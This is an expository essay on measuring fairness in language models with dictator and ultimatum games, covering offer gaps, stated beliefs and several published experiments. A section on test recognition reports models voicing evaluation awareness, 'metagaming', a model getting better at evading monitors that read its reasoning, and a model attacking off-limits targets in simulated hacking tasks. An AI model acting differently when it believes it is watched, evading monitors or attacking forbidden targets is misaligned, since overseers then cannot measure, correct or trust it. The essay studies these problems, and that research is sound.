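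Participants still rated the even split highest when the model acted for someone else, so they did not think that this role entitled it to keep more. On a scale from −1 to 1, the even split was rated about 0.20 lower when a model made it, and a slightly selfish gift of £4 was rated about 0.21 lower. Since the drops were similar, participants may have objected partly to the delegation itself.

A month later, 1,505 people in the United States rated rejections in the ultimatum game. They considered it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to reject it. They considered it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer from a model than the same offer from another person, but this difference was reliable only for offers of more than half the money. An agent that keeps most of the money for its user may therefore serve the user's financial interest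 and still break a norm that people apply to agents.

### What the model has read

A model may recall the ultimatum game from published work, which includes both the fair offers people make and the minimal offer standard theory predicts. Recall can therefore look like fairness or self-interest. For example, GPT-5 mini wrote that a rational responder should accept anything above zero, so offering 1% was best. It could have worked this out or recalled it from a textbook.

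Araujo and Uhlig call the copying of published results "Parrot Mode", and they concluded from the models' explanations that it played little or no role. The explanations are weak evidence, because a model can use a remembered result without mentioning it. Araujo and Uhlig also caution that the explanations do not reliably show what produced an offer. The offers are better evidence against simple copying of human behavior, since the models' average offers ranged from 7.5% to 68%, but they do not rule out copying of the theory. Cook and colleagues also found signs of some recall in the reasoning they read.

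### Whether the model recognizes a test

A model may realize that it is in an experiment even if it does not know which game it is playing. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests. OpenAI's September 2026 system card, or technical safety report, for GPT-6 Astra includes more recent figures from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested the model for deception and sabotage in six simulated environments. The model's written reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

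OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its main findings include that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Such evasion makes it harder to measure whether a model recognizes a test, because researchers check this mainly by reading what the model writes before it answers.

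None of these tests involved sharing money, so the rates may differ in a dictator game. They could well be higher, since real users seldom ask an assistant to split $100 with "another player".

A model that recognizes it is being tested may give more or less than it otherwise would. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario. The company notes in its GPT-6 Astra card that good behavior in such cases may not reflect true alignment, and that a model may behave carelessly because it believes the environment is a toy. A model may give half because it expects a grader to reward fairness. In a typical one-shot prompt there is no recipient, and a model that concludes this has little reason to give anything.

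The UK's AI Security Institute faced a similar problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking tasks. The model sometimes attacked off-limits targets, but it also often considered whether the environment was simulated. The institute noted that if the model attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets.

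### Remedies and their limits

Disguising a game in a new story, such as Cook and colleagues' currency trader or landlord, removes the familiar wording but brings in new norms, so a fall in giving may have nothing to do with whether the agent recognizes the game. Using several unrelated stories with the same payoffs would help, because behavior that appears in all of them is less likely to come from the norms of any one setting.

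Starting from real work can make a test more realistic. To simulate deployment, OpenAI took past coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation fixed and had GPT-6 Astra write the next turn. When another model compared each simulated version with the real one, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations, which came from a mix of models.

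Researchers could test sharing in the same way by taking a real negotiation and letting the model write the next offer. They would lose some of the control that makes the games useful, because real counterparties can often walk away, complain or offer future business.

When testers suspect that a model has memorized a test's answers, they can use newer material. After its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, OpenAI worried about contamination and built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. This method works less well for sharing games. A new software flaw may need a new solution, but changing the amount in a dictator game to $137 leaves the same two obvious answers, giving half or giving nothing.

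*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplied all the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by a constant, which makes the numbers unfamiliar without changing any player's best response. But the size of the numbers can itself affect behavior. Four of Araujo and Uhlig's six models made lower offers when the sums were larger. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 would accept about 5% less than a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk when that value was $10, and about 15% less when it was $10 million.

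Changing the ratio between the payoffs is a stronger check. In the tripled dictator game, the recipient gets three times what the dictator gives, so a remembered rule to give half no longer produces equal payoffs. But the recipient also gains more from each unit given, so the results cannot be compared directly with gifts in the ordinary dictator game.

Consistent answers across many versions of a choice do not prove that a model has a stable preference either. Mikaelson and colleagues rewrote one choice in 37 ways and added 31 different sentences to it, and the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed. The researchers suspect that the models calculate the expected value each time rather than having a stable attitude toward risk. A model that always gives half could likewise be applying a simple rule.

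**Payoffs that help with the task.** Two agents could divide a limited budget of web searches that each needs to finish its own assignment. Keeping more searches would then have a real benefit, which researchers could measure by how much each extra search improved the agent's work. The GPU cores in Mikaelson and colleagues' experiment were a step in this direction, but the task was hypothetical.

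A real budget would raise *v*, the weight on the agent's own payoff, but it wouldn't show whose interest that weight represents. The agent needs the searches to complete an assignment somebody gave it, so it may keep them out of diligence rather than selfishness. This limitation may be acceptable to someone who wants to predict how a working agent will treat others, because such agents usually have assignments too.

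**Excluding runs that mention a test.** Researchers can check whether a result holds after excluding every run in which the model's reasoning mentions an evaluation. OpenAI did this with its simulated coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion. The same check on dictator gifts would show whether the generosity depends on runs in which the model mentions the experiment. It would miss any run in which the model recognized the experiment but didn't mention it.

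## Comparing offers with and without a veto

The ultimatum game is a dictator game with a veto added, so having an agent play both is a natural test of its fairness. The offer gap is the agent's average ultimatum offer minus its average dictator gift, both as shares of the sum being divided. A positive gap suggests that the agent offers more because the responder could reject the offer. EconPort, an online library of teaching material on experimental economics, presents the comparison as a way to find out how much of an ultimatum offer comes from altruism, measured by the dictator gift, and how much from fear of rejection, measured by the gap.

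### The four premises

The subtraction works only if four things are true:

1. A dictator's gift earns the dictator nothing.
2. The two games differ only in the veto.
3. The agent understands what the veto does.
4. The agent's gift leaves room for a higher offer.

Dictators may give to win the experimenter's approval, even though the recipient cannot respond. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, describe an experiment in which Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues had dictators fill envelopes in private with dollar bills and slips of paper, so that nobody could tell who had left what. Two thirds left no money and fewer than 6% left half. Bolton and colleagues then tested the effect of observation and found none. They think differences in the written instructions explain why dictators give more in some studies than in others. A language model might also give to please a grader.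 But an agent that wants approval presumably wants it in both games, so higher offers in the game with a veto would still show that the veto matters. Researchers should not call the dictator gift intrinsic until they know whether it depends on approval.

The second premise is hard to satisfy with language models, because explaining a veto changes the prompt. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) found in *Benevolent Dictators?* that the system prompt significantly affected how models behaved as dictators. A wording change, such as the new role name in Zhang and colleagues' ultimatum prompt, could therefore create or hide a gap in offers. To avoid this, researchers could let the other player reject the division in both games and use the same prompt except for the last sentence, which would specify either that a rejection leaves both players with nothing or that it has no effect.

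An agent can also read that the responder may reject an offer without working out that it would lose its own share if the responder did so. Experimenters check for this with control questions, such as how much the proposer has left after a rejection. A correct answer helps, but a model can state a rule and then ignore it when it chooses. Suppose developers use rewards to train an agent only on ultimatum games until it always offers 40, and then remove the veto. If the agent still gives 40, it may have learned to output 40 regardless of what the input says about rejections. A stronger check than control questions is to change what a rejection does and see whether the offers change.

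The last premise fails when an agent is already generous. As *Social preferences across different populations* points out, a veto raises an offer only if the proposer believes that the amount it would have given freely is too small for the responder to accept. Let *g* be the agent's dictator gift and *r* the offer it would make purely to avoid rejection. Its ultimatum offer is the larger of the two, so

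offer gap = max(*r* − *g*, 0)

If *r* is 40, the gap is 40 for an agent that would freely give nothing, 10 for one that would give 30, and zero for one that would give 40 or more, even though they all have the same beliefs about rejection. The gap measures how far the free gift falls short of what the agent thinks the responder will demand. Fehr and Schmidt prove a version of this for their formula, in which a proposer whose weight on being ahead, *b*, is above 0.5 offers half the money, whatever the responder's acceptance threshold is.

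Experimenters can tell the agent that the responder considers any offer below 60 unacceptable. In the dictator version, the recipient has the same opinion but no veto. An agent that freely gives 50 then has a reason to offer more only in the game with the veto.

### Three pairs of choices

Consider three agents that each divide 100 units.

If an agent gives 0 without a veto and offers 40 with one, the whole offer was strategic, assuming the premises hold. The agent may have calculated the 40 or remembered it from published experiments. A gift of 0 doesn't prove that the agent is indifferent to inequality. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, an agent with *b* = 0.4 gives nothing in the ordinary dictator game. But if the gift is multiplied by four, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' prompts, the same agent would give 20. Both players would then have 80, which has a utility of 80, while keeping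 everything has a utility of only 100 − 40 = 60.

An agent may give 50 without a veto and offer 50 with one because it is unconditionally fair, because it was trained to split evenly, or because it fails to notice the veto. Half may also be a focal point, an answer that stands out for reasons unrelated to fairness. *Uncovering the fairness of AI* (Dodivers and Rafai, 2025) examines whether this explains ChatGPT's even splits, which earlier researchers had interpreted as fairness. An agent that strongly fears rejection might also offer half, since almost any responder would accept it. These results do show that the agent gives half without a veto, which may be all that a recipient with no bargaining power needs to know.

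The argument cannot explain an agent that gives 50 in the dictator game but offers 30 in the ultimatum game. A veto is a reason to offer more, so if the premises held, the offer could not be lower than the gift. Something else must have changed between the games. The agent may have misunderstood the rules, or it may treat the ultimatum game as a contest and the dictator game as a request for kindness. It may also be more generous to a recipient who is helpless. The gift of 50 could still be intrinsic, and the offer of 30 could still be strategic if the agent expects the responder to accept it.

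### The comparison in people

In the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, the players sat in two rooms and each pair divided $5 or $10. Of the 67 ultimatum offers made for real money, none was below 20% of the sum and 82% were between 40% and 50%, according to Fehr and Schmidt. Gifts in the dictator game, which has no veto, varied much more. In the paid $10 version, 21% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3, according to Bolton and colleagues. The average gift was roughly a fifth of the sum. Doubling the money from $5 to $10 did not change the results of either game.

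Most of the proposers must have been responding to the veto, but perhaps not all, since some dictators gave half without one and might have offered half in either game. Each dictator played only once, so the experiment could not compare any one person's gift with their offer.

An average gap can come from people whose individual gaps are very different. Suppose 40 of 100 people have *b* = 0.6, the other 60 care only about their own money, and everyone knows that responders will accept a third or more. The 40 give half in both games, while the 60 give nothing as dictators and offer a third as proposers. The average gift is 20% and the average offer is 40%, both close to what experimenters often find. The average gap is 20 points, although the gap is zero for 40 people and about 33 points for the other 60.

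Researchers can remove this ambiguity between individuals by having one language model play both games in separate contexts. They still need to examine the spread of offers as well as the average, because a single model can also give very different answers.

### Ten language models, five sums

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared ten models' offers with and without a veto. They started from an ultimatum experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India, with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a sum of 200,000 rupees and a dictator version. Their prompts also stated that the player already had either 0 or 493 rupees.

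Two games, five sums and two levels of wealth make 20 combinations. The researchers ran each combination 150 times on every model, for 3,000 responses per model, and excluded answers that did not follow the instructions. They collected the data between February 2025 and January 2026, so even the newest models tested are now well behind the best current models.

The table gives each model's average over the five sums, with equal weight on each:

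| Model | Dictator gift (%) | Ultimatum offer (%) | Offer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 3.3 | 18.8 | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4 | 37.4 | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1 | 45.3 | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1 | 24.9 | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | +3.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0 | 36.7 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8 | 1.5 | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 34.7 | −11.5 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8 | 22.5 | −26.3 |
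| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6 | 5.1 | −29.5 |

(Two of the names may be wrong. The paper's appendix lists the identifier of GPT-5 for "GPT-5.1" and that of Claude Opus 4.5 for "Opus 4.1".)

Only five models offered more when the recipient had a veto than without one, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for every sum except the largest. DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of strategic fairness. It gave almost nothing as a dictator, and although its most common offer as a proposer was one rupee, it often offered more. Its written reasoning as a proposer included estimates of how little it could offer without being rejected. In one example with 20 rupees to divide, the reasoning included the fact that people often reject offers below 20%, and the model chose to offer 5 rupees.

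DeepSeek-R1 also has the smallest positive gap, which shows why gap size is a poor measure of how strategic an agent is. It gave nothing when the responder had no veto (*g* was zero), but it often seems to have predicted that the responder would accept very little (*r* was small).

The results varied widely with the sum being divided, which the averages don't show. With 20 rupees, GPT-5.1 gave 46% as a dictator and offered 50% when the recipient had a veto. With 200,000 rupees it gave 47% and offered 48%, so for both sums it split the money nearly evenly with or without a veto. With 2,000 rupees, however, it gave 13% and offered 43%. Sonnet 4.5 offered less with a veto than it gave without one for four of the sums, but with 2,000 rupees it offered 40% and gave 20%.

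Repeating a prompt does little to resolve such inconsistencies. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in every dictator run, with 300 runs each at 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees. Those runs establish its answer to these prompts very precisely, but a small change of wording could still produce a different answer.

#### Larger sums and prior wealth

A proposer who fears rejection can offer a smaller share of a larger sum, because a responder loses far more by refusing 10% of 20,000 rupees than by refusing 10% of 20 rupees. The villagers' average offer fell from 24% of the smallest sum to 12% of the largest. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily, from 5.9% to 0%. Opus 4.1 offered 23%, 37%, 8%, 14% and 13% as the sums rose.

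A dictator's offer can't be rejected at any sum, so if fear of rejection explains the gap between offers with and without a veto, the gap should shrink as the money increases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap was instead larger for the two largest sums (24 and 17 points) than for the three smallest (between 10 and 12 points).

Prior wealth had no significant effect on the villagers' offers, but nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt said they already had 493 rupees. The drop was about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and 4 or less for the others. An inequality-averse proposer who counted this money would offer more, because it would start out ahead. A strategic proposer might offer less, because losing the new sum would matter less to someone with savings. Polachek and colleagues estimated the effect of wealth only for ultimatum offers. If dictator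 gifts fell by as much, fear of rejection could not explain the drop.

### Whether a reversed gap shows misunderstanding

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models that gave more in the dictator game than they offered in the ultimatum game do not understand the strategic nature of an ultimatum offer. A missing gap between the two amounts would not establish this, since an agent that is fair regardless of the veto has no gap either. But unconditional fairness does not fit these models well, because most of their gaps are reversed rather than missing. A model that could not tell the games apart should give about the same in both, but GPT-4 gave 49% in the dictator game and offered 22% in the ultimatum game, so it was responding to some difference between the prompts.

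In an earlier study, a reversed gap did come with direct evidence of misunderstanding. In *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) asked text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, to advise people who had €10 to divide. On average, it told dictators to give €6.44 and proposers to offer €4.13. The pattern held at all three temperatures tested.

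The researchers also asked the model control questions. It answered those about the dictator game correctly, but when asked what a proposer would have after the other player rejected an offer of €2, it consistently answered €10 instead of nothing. A proposer who believed that would have no reason to fear a rejection and might even prefer one. Schmidt and colleagues also suggest that the model may have seen the dictator game as calling for kindness and the ultimatum game as competitive, though their experiment could not test this.

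Polachek and colleagues report no control questions, but some of their results suggest that misunderstanding was not the problem. Kimi K1.5 offered exactly one rupee in all 300 runs with 20 rupees to divide, and in every run with 200 rupees. One rupee is the offer that follows from backward induction. The same model gave away 25% and 47% of those sums as a dictator, and this generosity is the result that needs explaining.

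The prompts may be part of the answer. Andersen and colleagues worded their instructions to encourage low offers, so that they could see how responders would react. The ultimatum prompt for the models keeps this wording, which includes a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, and that the proposer should therefore offer as little as possible. The dictator prompt contains only a shorter reminder that the lowest offer leaves the proposer with the most money. A model that relied on the argument about responders would treat a low offer as unlikely to be rejected. *Social preferences across different populations* left out human ultimatum experiments that revealed the theoretical solution in advance, on the grounds that this could obviously influence the players.

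DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shows that a model can notice the hint. In one run, it repeatedly observed that the instructions were pushing it toward an offer of one rupee, while the request to respond as a human suggested a higher one.

The wording also had large effects elsewhere in the experiment. Every prompt opened by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and a second version of the ultimatum prompt repeated this instruction near the end. The researchers estimated that the repetition raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30 percentage points, which would be roughly enough to erase its reversed gap. They estimated that it raised GPT-4's offers by 15 points, which would remove a little over half of its gap, and lowered Sonnet 4.5's by about 7. The dictator prompt had no second version, so the experiment does not show what the gaps would have been if the prompts for both games had repeated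 the instruction.

The reversed gaps for these five models show that the prompts produced different behavior, but not that the models failed to understand the veto. A better test would remove the advice from both prompts, match the rest of the wording and ask each model what happens after a rejection.

### Weakening the veto by degrees

Experimenters can also vary the strength of the veto within one game instead of comparing two separate games. In a design that Ramzi Suleiman published in 1996, each player keeps a fraction *k* of their proposed share after a rejection. At *k* = 0 this is the ultimatum game, and at *k* = 1 a rejection changes nothing, so the proposer is effectively a dictator. If the proposer offers 20 of 100 units and *k* is 0.5, a rejection leaves the proposer with 40 and the responder with 10.

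Only one number in the instructions changes, which largely solves the problem of wording. The design also allows a sharper prediction about strategic agents. A responder with a Fehr-Schmidt weight of *a* = 1 on being behind rejects any offer below a third in the ordinary ultimatum game. Here, rejecting multiplies both payoffs, and therefore the difference between them, by *k*. The responder's utility from rejecting is then *k* times the utility from accepting, so rejecting is better only when accepting has negative utility. The threshold therefore stays at one third for every *k* below 1.

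A self-interested proposer who knows this has two sensible options. It can offer a third and keep about 67 units, or it can offer nothing, accept the rejection and keep 100*k*. Offering nothing pays more once *k* is above about 0.67. A proposer with *b* = 0.6 would offer half throughout:

| Fraction that survives a rejection (*k*) | Self-interested proposer offers | Proposer with *b* = 0.6 offers |
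|---|---|---|
| 0 (ultimatum game) | 33 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 (dictator game) | 0 | 50 |

Real proposers don't know the threshold exactly, so their offers would probably fall more gradually.

*Less power or powerless?* (2008) used a modified ultimatum game and found that people's offers fell as the balance of power shifted toward the proposer, but rose again when the recipient had no power at all. This is a human precedent for a reversed gap. A proposer who fully understands the veto and bargains hard with a weak recipient may still feel responsible for a powerless one.

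*Fairness is What You Can Get Away With* varied how difficult it was for responders to veto an offer, which they could do only by contributing jointly. Proposers divided the resources more equally when a successful rejection was easy or moderately difficult than when it was hard or impossible.

In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an unequal offer loses their own share, but the proposer keeps theirs. Bolton and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which proposers had $4 and chose between an even split and one that favored themselves, playing ten rounds with different partners. Over the last five rounds, the proposer chose the unequal split and the responder accepted it in 30% of the ultimatum games, compared with 100% of the impunity games. Hiding the players' choices from the experimenter raised the ultimatum figure only to 46%, so the threat of punishment seems to have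 mattered much more than being watched.

These impunity players were more selfish than dictators usually are. Bolton and colleagues' own experiment suggests this may be because people decide how much to give based on all the money available in a session instead of game by game. A test that has an agent play many rounds in one context could have the same problem.

In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games* (Shor, 2009), the proposer decided whether the receiver could reject the offer. An agent that sees the veto only as a threat to its earnings should always remove it. An agent that keeps the veto and then offers half gives up some control for no financial gain, though it may do so only because it considers this the more respectable choice.

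Varying *k* would also help to explain the reversed gaps in language models. A model that ignores the veto should offer the same amount at every value of *k*. If it instead offers less and less as *k* rises and then gives much more at *k* = 1, it is probably responding to the recipient's helplessness, as people did in *Less power or powerless?*

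## Beliefs about the partner: when a fair offer is the profitable one

The offer gap shows whether an agent offers more when the responder can refuse, but not what the agent expects the responder to do. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether an offer of half is fair or simply profitable.

Suppose a proposer has 100 units and can offer 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50. Its expected payoff is the amount it keeps multiplied by the chance that the responder accepts. The table compares a responder who often rejects low offers with one who accepts anything:

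| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Expected payoff | Payoff if the responder accepts anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 30% | 24 | 80 |
| 30 | 70 | 60% | 42 | 70 |
| 40 | 60 | 90% | 54 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

With the responder who often rejects low offers, the proposer's best response (the action with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs) is to offer 40. Offering 50 earns only 4 units less on average, so either a slight preference for fairness or slightly more pessimism about acceptance could explain it. If the proposer thought that an offer of 40 had an 80% chance of acceptance instead of 90%, the expected payoff from that offer would be 48, and offering half would be the most profitable choice.

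The Fehr-Schmidt formula shows how slight the preference can be. If the responder accepts 40, the proposer is ahead by 20 and has a utility of 60 − 20*b*, where *b* is its weight on being ahead. If an offer of 40 has a 90% chance of acceptance, it is better than the 50 units from an even split only when *b* is below about 0.22. A proposer with *b* = 0.3 therefore offers half here, although it would give nothing as a dictator.

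The responder who accepts anything can still veto an offer, but the proposer has no reason to fear it. Offering 50 instead of 10 therefore lowers the proposer's payoff by 40 units, ten times as much as before, and only a proposer with *b* above 0.5 would do it.

Random errors are also less likely to produce a fair offer when it costs the proposer more. If a self-interested proposer's choices follow Cook and colleagues' formula with a noise parameter λ of 5 units, the proposer would offer 50 in about 29% of runs with the first responder, but only about once in 3,400 runs with the second.

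The same ambiguity arises with real people. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares Kenyan farmers with students. Sixty percent of the farmers offered at least 40% of the money, but only 11% of the students did. CORE Econ points out that even farmers with no altruism might have offered 40%, because 89% of farmers accepted that offer and lower offers were much less likely to succeed. A farmer who knew this could expect about 53 units out of 100 from offering 40, and at most 50 from offering half.

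### The identification problem

Several combinations of preferences and beliefs lead to the same choices, so collecting more choices of the same kind does not show which combination is correct. Economists call this an identification problem. The standard reference for bargaining games is Manski (2002), *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games*.

Many researchers get around the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that proposers know how often responders accept each offer. Castillo and Cross (2004), in *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments*, object that this is circular, because an experimenter who wants to learn what kinds of players there are has to assume that the players already know. Without the assumption, their method could only narrow the range of possible proportions for each kind of player.

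Choices alone rule out very little. Castillo, Cross and Freer found that 94% of proposers' choices were consistent with some belief about responders, given only mild restrictions on preferences.

Rational expectations make even less sense for a language model that is told only that it faces "another player". The model's belief about that player can't be accurate or inaccurate until the researcher specifies which group of people or programs the player comes from.

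### Asking people what they expect

A more direct solution is to ask proposers what they expect. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, did this with members of a broadly representative Dutch internet panel. Each pair divided €10, but proposers could not offer an even split. Responders said in advance which of the eight possible offers they would accept. A separate group played the dictator game.

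| Offer (% of the sum) | Responders who accepted it (%) | Proposers who offered it (%) | Dictators who gave it (%) | Proposer's expected payoff (% of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 5 |
| 15 | 16 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 13 |
| 30 | 32 | 4.2 | 10.8 | 22 |
| 45 | 93 | 39.3 | 51.1 | 51 |
| 55 | 92 | 53.1 | 25.0 | 41 |
| 70 | 68 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 20 |
| 85 | 58 | 0 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 100 | 55 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0 |

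The last column multiplies what the proposer keeps by the real acceptance rate. A self-interested proposer who knew these rates would have offered 45%. More than half of the 377 proposers offered 55% instead, which cost them about €1 on average. They may have been generous or misjudged the responders.

After the proposers had chosen, the researchers asked some of them how many people out of 100 would accept each offer, and asked the others how many would reject it. Proposers asked about acceptance predicted fewer acceptances than those asked about rejection, though the difference was small for offers near half. On average, the predictions differed substantially from what responders did, but many proposers correctly expected acceptance to fall for offers well above half.

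Bellemare and colleagues then combined the choices and predictions in one model. Each proposer multiplies the utility of each offer by their own estimate of its chance of acceptance, then picks the offer with the highest result, subject to some random error. The utility function is a version of the Fehr-Schmidt formula in which the penalties for unequal payoffs need not be proportional to the gap. They corrected the predictions for the effect of the wording. They also allowed beliefs and preferences to be related, and found that people who expected more acceptance tended to be less bothered by getting less than the other player.

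They tested the model on the dictators, whose choices they had not used to estimate it. It correctly predicted that 7% would give nothing. When they assumed rational expectations instead, the model predicted 67%.

This large error probably arose because actual acceptance rates rose so steeply, from 32% for an offer of 30% to 93% for an offer of 45%. A proposer who knew this would have a strong selfish reason to offer 45%. But proposers expected a much smaller increase, with the estimated chance of acceptance rising only from about 42% to 54% in the study's reference group. People with such beliefs have less selfish reason to avoid a low offer, so more of their generosity must come from preference.

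The model also suggests that people make similar offers for different reasons. In simulations of men without jobs, those under 35 with a high level of education gave the least as dictators but mostly made fair ultimatum offers, because they expected lower offers to be rejected. Men over 54 with less education made fair offers because they disliked inequality. An earlier version, *Actions and Beliefs* (2006), found that differences in preferences strongly affected what dictators and responders did but affected ultimatum offers less, because proposers also consider what responders will do.

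### The money that models give up

Without data on beliefs, researchers can still ask how much a model's offer would cost under an assumed belief. Araujo and Uhlig did this with the six models in their ultimatum experiment. They assumed that each responder has a fixed acceptance threshold, *t*. The most a proposer can earn from 100 units is then 100 − *t*, and the forgone payoff is the share of this maximum that the proposer fails to earn:

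forgone share = ((100 − *t*) − payoff) / (100 − *t*)

For human responders, *t* was 25% of the sum, so the most a proposer can earn is 75 out of 100. A proposer who offers 50 keeps 50 and forgoes 25/75, or 33%, of that maximum. A proposer who offers 20 earns nothing and forgoes 100%. For AI responders, *t* was the average of the lowest shares that the same model said it would accept as a responder.

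By this measure, the models gave up a great deal. GPT-5 mini did best when playing for itself against another AI, giving up about 8%, but against a person it gave up about 60%. The four other models with results for both kinds of responder gave up 65% to 97% when playing for themselves against a person. Araujo and Uhlig concluded that the models clearly did not try to maximize their expected payoff.

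The measure counts offering too much and offering too little as the same kind of loss. When Llama 3.3 70B played for itself against another AI, it forwent about 96% because it gave away nearly everything. When Gemma 3 27B advised a person who faced another person, it forwent 100% because it recommended offering almost nothing, which the assumed responder would reject. Llama's offers may reflect generosity or an extreme fear of rejection, while Gemma's advice may reflect greed and too much optimism.

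The assumed acceptance thresholds also affect the results. When DeepSeek's model advised a person who faced an AI, it recommended offering about 10%. This offer was counted as forgoing 100% of the possible earnings, because the model had asked for more than 10% when it played the responder. If the AI were assumed to accept any offer, the same advice would forgo only about 10%. The 25% threshold for people is also questionable, since fewer than a third of the Dutch responders accepted 30%.

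Assuming a sharp threshold also makes a cautious offer seem to lose more. A proposer who is sure that a person will accept 25 has no reason to offer 50, which would lose 33% of the possible payoff under Araujo and Uhlig's assumption. But with the acceptance chances in the first table above, offering 50 loses only 4 of a possible 54 units, or about 7%. A model that expects those chances could be close to maximizing its payoff and still receive a poor score.

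Some offers are too generous for any reasonable belief about the responder to explain. Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of $10, keeping 8%. Even if that offer were certain to be accepted, it would earn more than an even split only if the responder had less than a 16% chance of accepting half. In the responder's role in the same situation, the model's answer was that it would accept about 2%.

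#### The reasons the models gave

The models often defended generous offers as protection against rejection. Mistral 7B, advising a person who faced an AI, suggested keeping $1 and offering $9 to make it more likely that the person would get something. When models mentioned fairness, they usually presented it as a way to get the offer accepted. Many also argued that they did not know what the responder wanted, so a large offer was safest.

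If these explanations are accurate, the offers were strategic, even if they looked generous. Araujo and Uhlig moved toward this view in a revised abstract, where they write that the "altruistic" offers actually reflect acceptance risk. But the evidence is still the models' own explanations, and some of those were plainly confused. Models described the game as zero-sum, although a rejection leaves both players with nothing, or appealed to tit-for-tat, which requires more than one round.

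The models had to give their explanation before the amounts, so the explanation could have influenced the offer, or it could have been a plausible justification for an offer the model was already likely to make. Araujo and Uhlig did not ask the models how likely the responder was to accept each amount. They also didn't include a responder known to accept anything. A model that was making fair offers to avoid rejection should offer that responder much less.

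### Whether a model acts on the belief it states

Researchers can ask a model how likely a responder is to accept an offer of 30, but the answer is useful only if the same belief guides the model's offers. With human participants, experimenters often check this by assuming that people prefer more money and testing whether each choice maximizes the person's expected payoff. That assumption is hard to justify for a language model.

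In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed two tests that make no assumption about what the model values, and applied them to medical diagnosis. In one context, the model reads about a patient and states the probability of a disease. In another, it reads the same information and decides whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers also know, or have simulated, whether the patient has the disease.

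One test is whether the stated belief contains all the information relevant to the decision. Suppose the model gives each of two patients a 40% chance of having the disease but diagnoses only one of them. If the patients it diagnoses at 40% have the disease more often than the others at 40%, its decisions must reflect information that the stated probability left out. Formally, the action should be statistically independent of the true condition, given the stated belief.

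A model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would pass this test. Yamin and colleagues therefore also test whether actions shift with the belief. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should move toward actions that are more valuable when the disease is present. Let *p* be the stated probability, *q*ₐ(*p*) the chance that the model takes action *a*, and *d*ₐ how much more that action is worth if the patient has the disease than if not. The sum

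Σₐ *q*ₐ(*p*) *d*ₐ

should never fall as *p* rises. Because the researchers do not know what the model values, they look for any set of values *d*ₐ that would make this true. If none exists, no plausible set of preferences can connect the stated beliefs to the actions.

They tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks, which makes 16 combinations. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Every combination failed the test of whether the belief contained all the relevant information. To see how much was missing, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated belief, then added the model's action. This reduced the average prediction error by about 5% for GPT-5 at its high setting and for DeepSeek-R1, 6% for GPT-5 at its minimal setting, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. (Only the figures for Llama and GPT-5's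 high setting were reliably above zero.)

The models did better on the other test. In nine of the 16 combinations, actions clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the stated belief changed. Another six were compatible with a weaker version of this pattern, in which the sum sometimes stays the same. Only Llama 4 Scout, when diagnosing children with fever, clearly violated it.

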